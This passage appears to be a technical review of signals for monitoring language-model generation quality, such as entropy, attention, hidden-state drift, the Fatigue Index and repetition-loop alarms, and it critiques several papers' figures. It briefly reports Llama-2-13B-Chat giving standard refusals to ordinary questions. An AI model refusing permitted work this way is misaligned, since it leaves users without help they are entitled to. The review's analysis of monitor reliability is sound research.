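The score does not distinguish a lasting fall in entropy from the end of a brief spike. If entropy goes from 0.1 to 2.0 to 0.3, the sum is 1.69, even though entropy ends higher than it started. Entropy has to rise before it can fall again, so a trace full of "Wait" could score highly, although Guan and colleagues treat a burst of such words as a sign of trouble. Length also raises the score, because doubling a trace from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens with the same pattern of rises and falls doubles the sum but increases the divisor by only 10%. For monitoring, the running average is probably more useful.

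Jiang and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, giving a trace the bonus only if its answer was correct. A second phase rewarded shorter answers. The smallest model became 8.7% more accurate, with responses 20% shorter. They caution that a fall in entropy does not show that a reasoning step is right. Training on the signal could make it less useful to a monitor, because the model may learn to produce falls in entropy whether or not its reasoning is sound. Anyone monitoring such a model would have to test the signal again after training.

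### Agents and the software around them

An agent's token entropy also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its tools and feeds back the results. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models' runs in three open-source harnesses with a single reply without tools. With Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, token entropy often fell after a tool returned its result, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Entropy may fall simply because the result is easy to describe, even if it is misleading or came from a mistaken tool call.

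The link between entropy and error even changed direction. These are the results for Gemma on MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about images:

| Harness | Average token entropy of wrong runs |
|---|---|
| None (a single reply) | Low, especially in long runs |
| OpenCode | Low, especially in long runs |
| OpenClaw | Similar to correct runs |
| ZeroClaw | Higher than in correct runs |

A high-entropy alarm tuned in ZeroClaw would therefore miss the long, low-entropy failures in OpenCode, even though the model is the same. In OpenCode, the entropy of wrong runs peaked at about four tool calls, and among runs with six or more calls, the correct ones had higher entropy. An operator would need to set the normal range separately for each harness, and perhaps for different stages of a run.

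Zhou and colleagues calculated entropy from only the most probable tokens that the server returned, rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. Leaving out the rest of the vocabulary makes little difference if the returned tokens hold 99% of the probability, but if they hold 60%, the model may be much less certain than the calculated entropy indicates. Some of the low values could therefore be too low. This omission is unlikely to explain why the direction differs between harnesses, because they used the same calculation for all of them.

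### Length as a predictor

Long runs fail more often in several of these studies, so any entropy measure should be compared with a simple token count. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, made this comparison while testing a measure they call reasoning energy. For each reasoning step, they look at which tokens have similar hidden states and measure how much that pattern changes from one layer to the next:

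energy of a step = Σ over layers (1 − similarity of the pattern in this layer and the next)

They used Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-3-4B on six benchmarks, with at most 512 new tokens per trace. A simple classifier predicted wrong answers from 12 features of each trace, such as its average energy and how much the energy varied, plus the token count. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, on which a random ranking scores about the share of traces that are wrong:

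| Model and test | Random ranking | Token count | Energy features plus token count | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Gemma, MATH | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Llama, StrategyQA (true-or-false questions) | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

Token count beat random ranking in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and test. On StrategyQA with Llama, it also beat the combined features. The test sets had only about 140 to 160 traces each, so small differences could be due to chance.

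Length also appears to beat token entropy almost everywhere, but that comparison is unreliable. Excluding StrategyQA, entropy did worse than random ranking in 14 of 15 cases. Reversing a score that is consistently worse than chance would make it better than chance, so the team may have used confidence rather than uncertainty to predict errors. The zeros on StrategyQA are also suspicious. The paper attributes them to a limitation of confidence measures on true-or-false questions, but even the worst possible ranking would score well above zero when 41% of the traces are wrong.

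The paper's other measure, F1, combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of errors caught. It is not very informative here because flagging every trace as wrong would often score about as well. For Llama on StrategyQA, token count has an F1 of 0.58, the same as flagging every trace would.

Length is also hard to use during a run, because nobody knows the final length until the run ends. A monitor can use only the number of tokens so far, and a long run may have found its answer much earlier. Belkhiter and colleagues studied three reasoning models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. In traces that ended correctly, the models first reached the right answer about a third of the way through on average, and the steps that followed were more often checks and conclusions. Length is an even more obvious predictor when a model gets stuck in a loop, because the loop makes the run long.

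### Attention entropy across layers

Entropy can also describe how widely a model spreads its attention over the context. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, use this in a system called Halo, which tries to stop a reasoning model before it goes wrong. At every token, Halo averages the entropy of the attention weights over all heads and layers, then adds to a running score:

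change in score = 0.85 × average attention entropy − 2.5

Attention entropy above 2.94 nats raises the score, and lower values reduce it. When the score reaches 5, the model summarizes the progress it considers verified, and the software deletes the rest of the reasoning from the context. Eleven tokens with an attention entropy of 3.5 nats would be enough to raise the score from zero to 5.

The paper's definition sets no lower limit on the score. At an entropy of 0.8, which the paper gives as a normal value in one example, each token lowers the score by 1.82. After a hundred such tokens the score would be −182, and it would then take almost 400 tokens with an entropy of 3.5 to set off the alarm. A fixed threshold also has the problem of dilution. Attention spread equally over 19 tokens already has an entropy of 2.94, so a head with equal weights would stay above the threshold for nearly the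 whole run.

In more than 500 runs of LLaMA-3-70B on competition math, the score had an average correlation of 0.88 with the distance between the model's hidden states and an ideal path. This figure is hard to interpret because the ideal states supposedly came from GPT-4o, whose hidden states outsiders cannot access, and the paper does not explain how the team got them or compared them with LLaMA's. The score and the distance may also both grow with length, which would make them correlate even if attention entropy predicted nothing.

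Attention entropy typically rose sharply two to four tokens before the reasoning collapsed. The choice of layers made a difference:

| Attention entropy taken from | Correlation with drift | Average warning in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.88 | 3.2 |
| The most variable head | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| Last layer | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| First half of the layers | 0.54 | 0.5 |

The 3.2-token lead is probably smaller than the error in the labels. To calibrate Halo, people marked the collapse by hand as the first step where the logic went wrong, and readers of long agent trajectories often place that step many steps apart. If they mark it slightly late, an alarm that appears to come three tokens early could actually come after the error.

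If the three-token lead is real, software can use it. At 50 tokens a second, it lasts 0.06 seconds, which is too short for a person to react but long enough for a program to pause the run. During the pause, the program can sample several answers, ask another model to check the last step, or go back a sentence and try again. Each false alarm triggers the same extra work, so the method is practical only if false alarms are rare. The paper reports that the reasoning went wrong more than 85% of the time after the score crossed the threshold, but not how many failures occurred without an alarm.

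## The Fatigue Index: combining the three signals

Prompt attention, hidden-state drift and token entropy all change in runs that go well, so an alarm that uses only one of them will often be wrong. Marwah and colleagues argue that a usable monitor has to combine them, because attention can drop briefly without consequences, drift grows slowly even in stable runs, and entropy varies with the content. Their Fatigue Index adds the three together to give a number between 0 (healthy) and 1 that software can update while the model is writing.

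### From three readings to one number

The attention reading, A, is the sum of the attention weights on the first 64 tokens of the prompt, or on the whole prompt if it is shorter, averaged over the heads of the last layer. It therefore leaves out attention to an instruction at the end of a long prompt. D is the hidden-state drift since the end of the prompt, and E is the token entropy in nats.

Each reading then becomes a penalty between 0 and 1:

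attention penalty = 1 − A

drift penalty = D / κ

entropy penalty = (3.8 − E) / 3.8 if E is below 3.8

entropy penalty = 0 if E is between 3.8 and 5.0

entropy penalty = (E − 5.0) / β if E is above 5.0

Each penalty is capped at 1. The drift penalty reaches this maximum when the distance equals the cap κ, and β sets how quickly the entropy penalty grows once entropy exceeds the healthy band. Marwah and colleagues chose both values in a small preliminary test and then kept them fixed, but their list of default settings includes neither, so a reader cannot recompute the index from the paper alone.

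The index is a weighted sum:

Fatigue Index = 0.40 × attention penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty + 0.25 × drift penalty

The weights are based on judgment rather than fitted to data. Attention has the largest weight because it should be the most directly related to following instructions. Entropy has the second largest because it is linked to repetition, and drift has the smallest because it is noisier.

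Here are some examples. They are calculations from the published formula, not measurements:

| Attention | Entropy | Drift, as a share of its cap | Attention part | Entropy part | Drift part | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 60% | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 60% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| near 0 | 4.4 | 0% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| near 0 | 4.4 | 40% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
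| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

The paper reports an average entropy close to 0.3 for Llama-2-13B-Chat. At 0.3, the index is 0.83 whether the text is good or bad, because normal entropy varies too much between models for one fixed band to work for all of them.

The last two rows show a drawback of adding the signals together. An index of 0.50 sets off the alarm, so near-zero attention and a moderately large drift in the state trigger it even when entropy is ideal, but a complete collapse in entropy doesn't trigger it alone. *KV-Rescue* (2026), a method for reasoning models that discard part of their stored context to save memory, keeps the checks separate. It stops a run if the average entropy of recent tokens is too high, a sign of incoherent text, and detects loops by how well the recent text compresses. Each check has its own threshold, so an alarm also indicates the type of failure,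 whereas the Fatigue Index gives that information only if someone looks at its three parts.

### The axioms and the theorem

Marwah and colleagues justify the form of the index with five axioms. They present these as design requirements, not as facts about how models work:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | The index never falls when attention drops, drift grows or entropy moves further from its target |
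| Scale invariance | Rescaling a signal in a way that keeps its order also keeps the order of the index |
| Boundedness | The index stays between 0 and 1 |
| Temporal stability | A small change in the signals causes only a small change in the index |
| Compositionality | The index is a weighted sum with one term per signal |

A theorem in the appendix states that any additive measure satisfying all of these except temporal stability is a weighted sum of bounded, monotone functions of the three signals, up to a rescaling that keeps the order. The paper acknowledges that this fixes the additive form but not the weights. Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would satisfy the theorem just as well. The theorem adds little, because compositionality already requires a weighted sum.

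Scale invariance, taken literally, conflicts with a weighted sum. Suppose two runs have the same attention penalty. Run X has entropy and drift penalties of 0.5 each, while run Y has an entropy penalty of 0.2 and a drift penalty of 0.9. These add 0.300 to X's index and 0.295 to Y's, so X ranks worse. Squaring every penalty doesn't change which run is worse on each signal, but the entropy and drift penalties now add 0.150 to X's index and 0.217 to Y's, so Y ranks worse. The ranking of runs therefore depends on the penalty formulas, which the axioms don't specify.

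The monotonicity axiom also requires entropies equally far above and below 4.4 nats, the middle of the band, to count equally. The formula meets this requirement only if β is 3.8.

### How well the index identifies repetitive runs

The main experiments used OPT-2.7B, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters. It wrote up to 120 tokens in response to each of 27,405 questions from three datasets: HotpotQA (questions that need several facts), SQuAD (reading comprehension) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). The measure of failure was the repetition ratio, the share of generated tokens that repeat an earlier sequence exactly. The last two columns give its rank correlation with the index:

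| Dataset | Runs | Average index | Average repetition | Correlation, full run | Correlation, first 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 0.815 | 40.4% | 0.848 | 0.425 |
| SQuAD | 10,000 | 0.812 | 42.3% | 0.856 | 0.375 |
| TriviaQA | 10,000 | 0.833 | 46.7% | 0.820 | 0.404 |

More than 40% repetition is a lot for such short texts. Questions like these can often be answered in a few words, and a base model tends to keep writing afterwards, so some of the repetition may come from the task rather than the length of the run.

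The full-run correlation is strong, but the index and repetition are measured over the same tokens, so it doesn't show whether the index rises before repetition starts. The index over the first 20 tokens is a fairer test of prediction, but its correlation with repetition is only about 0.4. Even that may overstate how well the index predicts repetition, since some runs may already be repeating themselves by token 20.

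Marwah and colleagues accept that the index is not a strong early warning and describe the full-run correlation as their main supported result. However, they claim in their plain-language summary that the index "reliably predicts when output quality is about to deteriorate", which the experiments do not support.

They also tested how well the index and its parts separate the most repetitive quarter of HotpotQA runs, those with a repetition ratio of at least 0.6, from the rest:

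| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fatigue Index | 0.976 |
| Entropy alone | 0.954 |
| Drift alone | 0.929 |
| Attention alone (lower counts as worse) | 0.307 |

The index ranks 2.4% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.6% for entropy alone, so combining the signals helps with this task. However, high scores are common for this kind of failure. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) found that average entropy over recent tokens scored 0.966 to 0.997 on three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A rule that only checked whether the response had reached the length limit scored about 0.999.

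Entropy succeeds partly because repetition makes text predictable. Once a model has written the same sentence three times, the next word of the fourth copy is easy to predict, so entropy is low. Low entropy and a high repetition ratio are then two measurements of the same loop. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and note that outperforming entropy alone only partly answers the concern. A program that counts repeated phrases in the text would reproduce their label exactly, without access to the model's internals. To justify the extra work, the index would have to detect loops earlier or catch other failures as well.

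Several of the published figures disagree:

| Where | AUROC of the index | Best single signal | Correlation with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.95 | not given | 0.94 |
| Main text | 0.978 | drift, 0.951 | above 0.8 |
| Results tables | 0.976 | entropy, 0.954 | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Project page | 0.977 | entropy, 0.954 | above 0.84 |

The text and the table list different signals as having the best AUROC, but the differences are too small to matter. The correlation of 0.94 is a bigger problem, because none of the three datasets has a correlation close to that. The abstract also says the AUROC is for predicting "task degradation", but the label was repetition, and the paper does not test whether the index predicts wrong answers.

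### The most heavily weighted signal

An AUROC of 0.307 is worse than chance. In a random pair of one highly repetitive run and one less repetitive run, the highly repetitive run has more attention on the prompt about 69% of the time. The term with the largest weight therefore has the wrong sign for this kind of failure, and reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.693.

Marwah and colleagues reply that they include attention to detect neglected instructions, which a repetition score doesn't measure. That is a reasonable defense of including it, but the paper doesn't test whether low attention goes with neglected instructions. The weight of 0.40 is therefore based on a prior belief, and Marwah and colleagues agree that the comparison does not validate the weights.

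The index does surprisingly well given that its largest term points the wrong way, probably because this term hardly varies. In an earlier version of the paper, Marwah and colleagues plot "mean attention" values that never exceed about 0.010. Equal attention across a context of 192 tokens would give each token about 0.005, so these look like averages per token, whereas the formula uses a sum. On HotpotQA, the plotted values lie between 0.0076 and 0.0092, which over 64 tokens would add up to roughly half of all attention. If the index used this sum, it could not exceed 0.80, but its average curve rises towards 0.94, so the software probably used the average per token.

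If so, the attention penalty is about 0.99 in every run, and the attention part adds almost exactly 0.40 to every reading. A constant doesn't change which run scores higher, so attention would have practically no effect on the AUROC. The improvement over entropy alone would then come from adding drift. An index made from only entropy and drift would show whether this is right, but the paper does not report one.

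Marwah and colleagues calculated the AUROC for many sets of weights and found that it stayed between about 0.935 and 0.975, with a broad region of good results at moderate to high attention weights. They take this as evidence that the exact weights matter little, though elsewhere they list sensitivity to the weights as a question for future work. A near-constant attention term would also explain the result, because raising the weight of a term that barely varies mostly leaves the ranking unchanged.

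### Smoothing and hysteresis

Token entropy changes sharply from one token to the next, so the index does too. Marwah and colleagues average the index over a window of five readings before using it for alarms. They take a reading at every second token, so the window probably spans about ten tokens.

The alarm also uses hysteresis, which means that it switches on when the index reaches 0.50 but switches off only when the index falls below 0.40. Suppose the smoothed index goes through 0.45, 0.52, 0.47, 0.51, 0.43 and 0.38. With a single threshold at 0.50, the alarm would switch on, off, on and off again. With hysteresis, it comes on at 0.52 and stays on until 0.38.

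A single threshold produced 18.9 to 21.1 switches per run, depending on the dataset. Hysteresis reduced this to between 1.4 and 1.7, a fall of 91.7% to 93.1%. Marwah and colleagues say this makes the index ready for production use, but fewer switches do not mean fewer false alarms. An alarm that came on at the start of every run and stayed on would be useless, yet it would switch only once per run.

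The published formula comes close to producing an alarm that cannot switch off. The alarm switches off only when the index falls below 0.40, but when attention to the prompt is near zero, the attention part alone is 0.40. The alarm then stays on even if entropy returns to the healthy band and the hidden state returns to its starting point. With attention at 0.01, the lowest possible index is 0.396, so the alarm can switch off only if entropy is healthy and drift is below 1.6% of its cap.

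The reported counts don't quite fit this. An average above one switch per run means that some alarms turned off again, so either attention was higher in those runs or the software differs from the printed formula. Around 20 switches per run is also surprising for an index that averages 0.82, unless the single threshold, which the paper does not give, was well above 0.50.

### An alarm in most runs

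On HotpotQA the index averages 0.815, far above the alarm threshold of 0.50. Since its maximum is 1, at most 37% of runs can have an average below 0.50, and at least 63% must have reached the threshold at some point. Only about a quarter of the runs count as severely repetitive, so the alarm must have come on in at least half of the other runs, and probably in many more. The paper reports no false-alarm rate, so this is again a calculation from the published figures.

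In all three datasets, the average index rises sharply within the first five tokens, then climbs more slowly. Five tokens is perhaps four words, too few for the length of the run to have degraded the output. The early rise more likely comes from the definition of drift. D is zero at the end of the prompt, where the formula compares the state with itself, and it grows as soon as the model writes anything. If drift goes from zero to its cap, the index rises by 0.25, even in a healthy run.

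Marwah and colleagues interpret the similar curves on the three datasets as evidence that fatigue occurs in every domain. The curves would also look similar if they mostly reflected how the index works. In a separate test, the average index was 0.854 with ordinary prompts and 0.858 with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and changing the random seed left the average the same to three decimal places. The average is therefore reproducible, but this doesn't help distinguish good runs from bad ones.

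The high AUROC still means that the index ranks runs well by repetition, so a better threshold could make the alarm more useful. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, show how much this can matter. Their alarm score also combines signals:

alarm score = 0.7 × repetition in recent text + 0.3 × sudden rise in entropy

The software keeps a running total of how far this score exceeds a baseline and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. The test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 100 grade-school math problems. The initial baseline was 0.15, but the score averaged 0.23 even in healthy runs, and the alarm went off in 93% to 95% of all runs. The baseline was then raised to 0.41, which is higher than the scores of 90% of tokens in healthy runs. With the 4-bit version of the model, 38% of runs were bad. The alarm now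 caught 46% of the bad runs and went off in about 20% of the good ones, and 61% of alarms were correct.

The same adjustment would be simple for the Fatigue Index. An operator could record the index during healthy runs of the model and set the threshold near the top of the recorded range.

### Context length, position and precision

Marwah and colleagues also tested which conditions make the signals worse. They report curves for the individual signals, so the abstract's claim that the index itself rises earlier under these conditions is an inference.

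The context-length experiment used the same question and evidence each time, with neutral filler added to give contexts of 192, 964 and 1,446 tokens. Over the next 60 generated tokens, attention to the prompt was highest in the shortest context and near zero in the longest, as dilution would predict. Drift and entropy varied more in longer contexts. But the plotted attention lies between 0 and 0.010, so if these values go into the formula, the difference in attention between the shortest and longest contexts would change the index by at most 0.004.

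They then placed the same evidence at the front, in the middle or at the end of the prompt. Evidence at the front received 5 to 10 times as much attention as evidence elsewhere, throughout the 60 tokens. They see this as a bias that leads models to underuse later evidence. The evidence at the front may also simply have acted as an attention sink. The test didn't measure whether the model answered better with the evidence at the front, so it is unclear whether the extra attention had any effect.

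The last of these tests compared a model at 16-bit precision with the same model at 4 bits, a common way to save memory. Attention and drift were nearly the same, while entropy fell lower and varied more at 4 bits. However, the 4-bit entropy curve in the main plot is a reconstruction. According to a note in the paper, the original curve had a plotting error, and Marwah and colleagues rebuilt it from the statistics they had reported. The earlier version of the paper has no such note. Additional plots for HotpotQA and TriviaQA, over 100 tokens, show the same pattern and are better evidence. Even there, the two versions of the model may generate different texts once they differ on a token, and the text itself affects entropy.

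### Nine models

The abstract may give the impression that the index predicted repetition in nine models, but the correlations and AUROCs come from OPT-2.7B, which is not one of the nine. For the nine, the paper reports drift and entropy:

| Model | Type | Growth in drift | Average entropy | Lowest possible average index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-1B | Base | 0.102 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | Tuned | 0.104 | 1.43 | 0.62 |
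| OPT-1.3B | Base | 0.087 | 3.24 | 0.45 |
| BLOOM-3B | Base | 0.724 | 3.16 | 0.46 |
| StableLM-Zephyr-3B | Tuned | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Falcon-7B | Base | 0.041 | 2.83 | 0.49 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | Tuned | −0.001 | 3.38 | 0.44 |
| OPT-13B | Base | 0.114 | 2.30 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Tuned | 0.135 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The last column is calculated from the formula, assuming that attention is near zero and the hidden state has not moved. All nine models in the study have an average entropy below the healthy band, which starts at 3.8. Four of them would have an average index above the alarm threshold even with no drift. It is more likely that the band is in the wrong place than that all nine models are failing.

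Marwah and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning lowers entropy in small models but raises it at around 7 billion parameters. The two Falcon-7B models are the only pair that differs mainly in tuning. The other comparisons are between model families with different training data, such as TinyLlama and OPT. The reversal therefore depends on a single pair and may be specific to Falcon. The paper describes these results as observational and lists the same confounders.

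The other conclusion is that drift grows at about the same rate in models of all sizes, so larger models stay coherent despite drifting as much as smaller ones. The measured rates show no clear trend with size, but they differ widely. BLOOM-3B's rate is about 18 times Falcon-7B's, and Falcon-7B-Instruct shows no growth. The rates are also not on a common scale, because Euclidean distances depend on the length of a model's hidden-state vectors.

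Llama-2-13B-Chat had by far the lowest entropy because it often wrote standard refusals, which were grammatical but predictable. Marwah and colleagues call this "safety fatigue". Refusing an ordinary question is a failure, but a model can do it from the first word, without deteriorating during the run.

### Acting on the index

The index depends on its settings as well as on the model's output. *Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier demonstration, is a chat interface that displays the index while a model answers. It gives the three signals the same weights as the later paper but treats entropy from 1.5 to 3.0 as healthy. An entropy of 2.0 is therefore normal in *Chatsparent* but adds 0.17 to the index in the later paper.

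In the demonstration, Falcon-7B-Instruct had an average index of 0.36 on a single HotpotQA question. The later formula could give a value this low only if at least 10% of attention fell on the prompt. The demonstration treats attention as too low only below 0.010, so it probably converted attention into a penalty differently. Falcon's 0.36 in one paper and OPT's 0.82 in the other don't show that Falcon degraded less.

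The interface can also intervene by putting the prompt back in front of the recent text, either when attention falls or every 50 tokens. It can also insert a short self-check, or adjust the temperature to keep entropy near 2.8 nats. These measures lowered the average index to between 0.31 and 0.34, but the result is from one question, with no measure of whether the answer improved. The temperature adjustment is almost guaranteed to lower the index, because its target lies inside the entropy range that the index counts as healthy. The later paper states that it does not demonstrate any benefit from intervening.

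### What the index has not been shown to detect

Marwah and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their main validated claim is that the index detects repetition while a model is writing. This claim does not cover false statements or ignored instructions unless they also produce repetition. They describe the index as a correlational indicator, not a measurement of any mechanism inside the model. They also warn that output can be good when the index is high and bad when it is low, and they advise against using it as a general measure of safety. They tested the index only on question answering and did not compare it with other monitors.

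Repetition isn't always the main failure. In tests by Ettifouri and colleagues, 49% of the 4-bit model's wrong answers reached the 2,048-token limit, compared with 6% of its right ones. Yet the longest block of text repeated back to back made up, on average, only 2.4% of a wrong answer. The model usually kept writing without settling on an answer, rather than getting stuck in a loop. They also found that a general measure of repeated word sequences exceeded 0.6 even in correct solutions, because mathematical working reuses the same expressions. Marwah and colleagues' cutoff of 0.6 for severe repetition could therefore label good mathematical reasoning as a failure.

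The name can also mislead. Marwah and colleagues say they chose "cognitive fatigue" as an analogy, not as a claim about experience in language models. A tired person performs worse as their energy runs down and recovers with rest, whereas a model's weights stay the same throughout a run.

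## Repetition loops and whether an alarm can come before them

In a repetition loop, the model keeps repeating itself, usually until it reaches the token limit. Loops are good for testing early warnings because readers can usually tell where one begins, which is often impossible for other failures in long runs. In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues found that 73.66% of greedy continuations ended in repetition, and Welleck and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective, as De Negri and colleagues recount.

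### Which tasks and models produce loops

Loops are rare on most questions, so researchers often use tasks that provoke them. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 such tasks, 100 of each of seven types. Three types require long arithmetic, such as computing a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are puzzles, such as moving the disks of the Tower of Hanoi or working out which of 30 people are lying. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

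Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, which repeat a block of digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. These are the shares of tasks that ended in each:

| Model | Numerical | Statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9% | 2.9% | 20.8% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, thinking | 15.0% | 1.1% | 16.1% |
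| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

The first three are open models, sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty. The closed models ran at their default settings and are now old. Open reasoning models produced most of the statement loops, while numerical loops were common in every kind of open model. The rates were much lower on ordinary problems. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looped on 2 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

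Some of the numerical loops may be correct answers. One published example asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. LoopBench counts a repeating block of digits as a loop once it exceeds 500 tokens in total, so it would fail a model that answered correctly using one token per digit. Duan and colleagues chose the limit because no task was supposed to need more than 500 digits.

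A higher temperature usually reduces looping. The same DeepSeek model looped on 92% of tasks at a temperature of 0.1 and 19% at 1.0. But the rate for Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell only from 53% to 48% over the same range, because its numerical loops became more frequent.

### Why models enter loops

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) argue that models loop because of what they have failed to learn. With greedy decoding on AIME problems, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. If the small model imitated the large one perfectly, it would loop no more often than the large one does. The small model also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

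They reproduced one possible cause in a small transformer trained from scratch. The model had to find a path through a graph in which one junction had five branches, only one of them correct. In the training examples, the path took the correct branch 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. If the model can't tell the branches apart, it splits the 70% evenly among them, 14% each. Going back is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. In a reasoning model, the equivalent of going back might be restating a known fact when the next step of a proof is hard to find.

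Raising the temperature gets the model out of such loops, but the model still hasn't learned which branch is right. In a version of the task that also included some wrong turns, the model's paths at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

It is less clear whether larger models loop less. Pipis and colleagues found that they loop less within a model family. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between size and looping, but their results at a temperature of 0.1 differ by family. The looping rate fell from 92% to 67% as the distilled Qwen models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, but rose slightly with size in the Qwen3 models.

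### What changes inside the model

Duan and colleagues studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, and found that in statement loops the meaning began to repeat before the words did. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over each sentence and sorted the sentences of a run into 200 clusters. For example, "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem" fell into the same cluster. Some time before the model started to repeat itself word for word, its sentences were already cycling regularly through the same clusters.

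These examples all come from runs that ended in a loop. Any run of 1,000 sentences has to revisit some of its 200 clusters, so the warning sign would be the regular cycle. To judge how useful that sign is, we would need to know how often healthy runs also cycle this way.

Just before a statement loop, the model also wrote more high-entropy transition words, such as "Wait" and "But", and attended to them more. When the exact repetition began, token entropy fell abruptly towards zero. A low-entropy alarm would therefore go off after the repetition began, and might even be less likely than usual to go off just before it.

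Duan and colleagues compared the hidden states at the same word in successive repetitions and found that they became nearly identical, with cosine similarity approaching 1 and Euclidean distance approaching zero. The distance from the hidden state at the end of the prompt would then stop growing and repeat the same values in every cycle, so an alarm triggered by continued growth would miss a loop.

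Attention went mostly to the first tokens of the context and the latest 128, as it normally does in text that doesn't repeat. In a loop, however, the latest tokens are copies of what the model is about to write, and their share of attention kept rising. Attention to the copies makes the next copy more likely, which adds another copy to the context.

### Why a loop continues

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why such a state is stable. Many models encode position so that attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, not on where they are in the text. Suppose the text repeats every 20 tokens. The recent text before step 520 is then the same, at the same distances, as the recent text before step 500, so the attention scores, and therefore the predictions, are almost the same at both steps.

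Software that saves memory by keeping only the stored tokens that have received the most attention can make this worse. In a loop, these are the repeated tokens, so the software may discard the varied text that could have helped the model get out. LoopGuard instead removes the repeated text from the model's stored context and keeps the prompt's opening and a sample of the text between the opening and the loop. This reduced the share of looping runs by more than 90 percentage points on the team's own benchmark, which is also called LoopBench but has different tasks.

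Decoding settings can also make it impossible for the model to leave a loop. Top-p sampling at 0.9 discards the less probable tokens, so if the loop's next token has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only one left to sample. If a repeated sentence has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, full sampling gives a 98% chance of writing the sentence once more and a 14% chance of writing it 100 more times, while top-p at 0.9 makes both certain.

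Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured how often models become unable to leave a repetition loop, using eleven open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They fed each model passages repeated up to 200 times and recorded its predictions. With top-p at 0.9, the model could not leave the loop in the last ten repetitions for 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model. Half of the passages reached this state after 5 to 71 repetitions, so a model can often still leave a loop unaided for some time after it starts.

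Switching off top-p does not solve the problem, because the chance of escaping a loop may still be too small for the model to escape before the token limit. At a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped to the limit in 59 of 360 outputs such as tables and lists with its recommended settings, and in 53 with full sampling. Raising the temperature after an alarm may also have no effect, because some programs apply temperature after top-p. If top-p leaves only one token, that token has a probability of 1 at any temperature.

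A penalty that keeps growing works better. Chen and Wang tested one that triples each time the same continuation recurs. Across five models, 319 of 1,800 outputs looped until they reached the length limit with the recommended settings, and only one did with the penalty. Accuracy on mathematics tests stayed at its usual level in the two models tested on them. But the penalty interferes with repetition that the user wants. In a strict copying test, successes fell from 126 to 76 of 160 for one model and from 120 to 62 for the other.

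### A cumulative-sum alarm

Signals that precede a loop tend to be weak and noisy, so a single high value means little. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up how far the signal exceeds a reference value k:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold h. Suppose k is 0.5 and h is 0.8:

| Step | x | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
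| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The alarm goes off at the fifth value. If the same values come in the order 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7, the sum never exceeds 0.4 and the alarm doesn't go off. The alarm therefore responds to a sustained rise rather than to brief spikes. Hysteresis, which the Fatigue Index uses, mainly affects when an alarm switches off.

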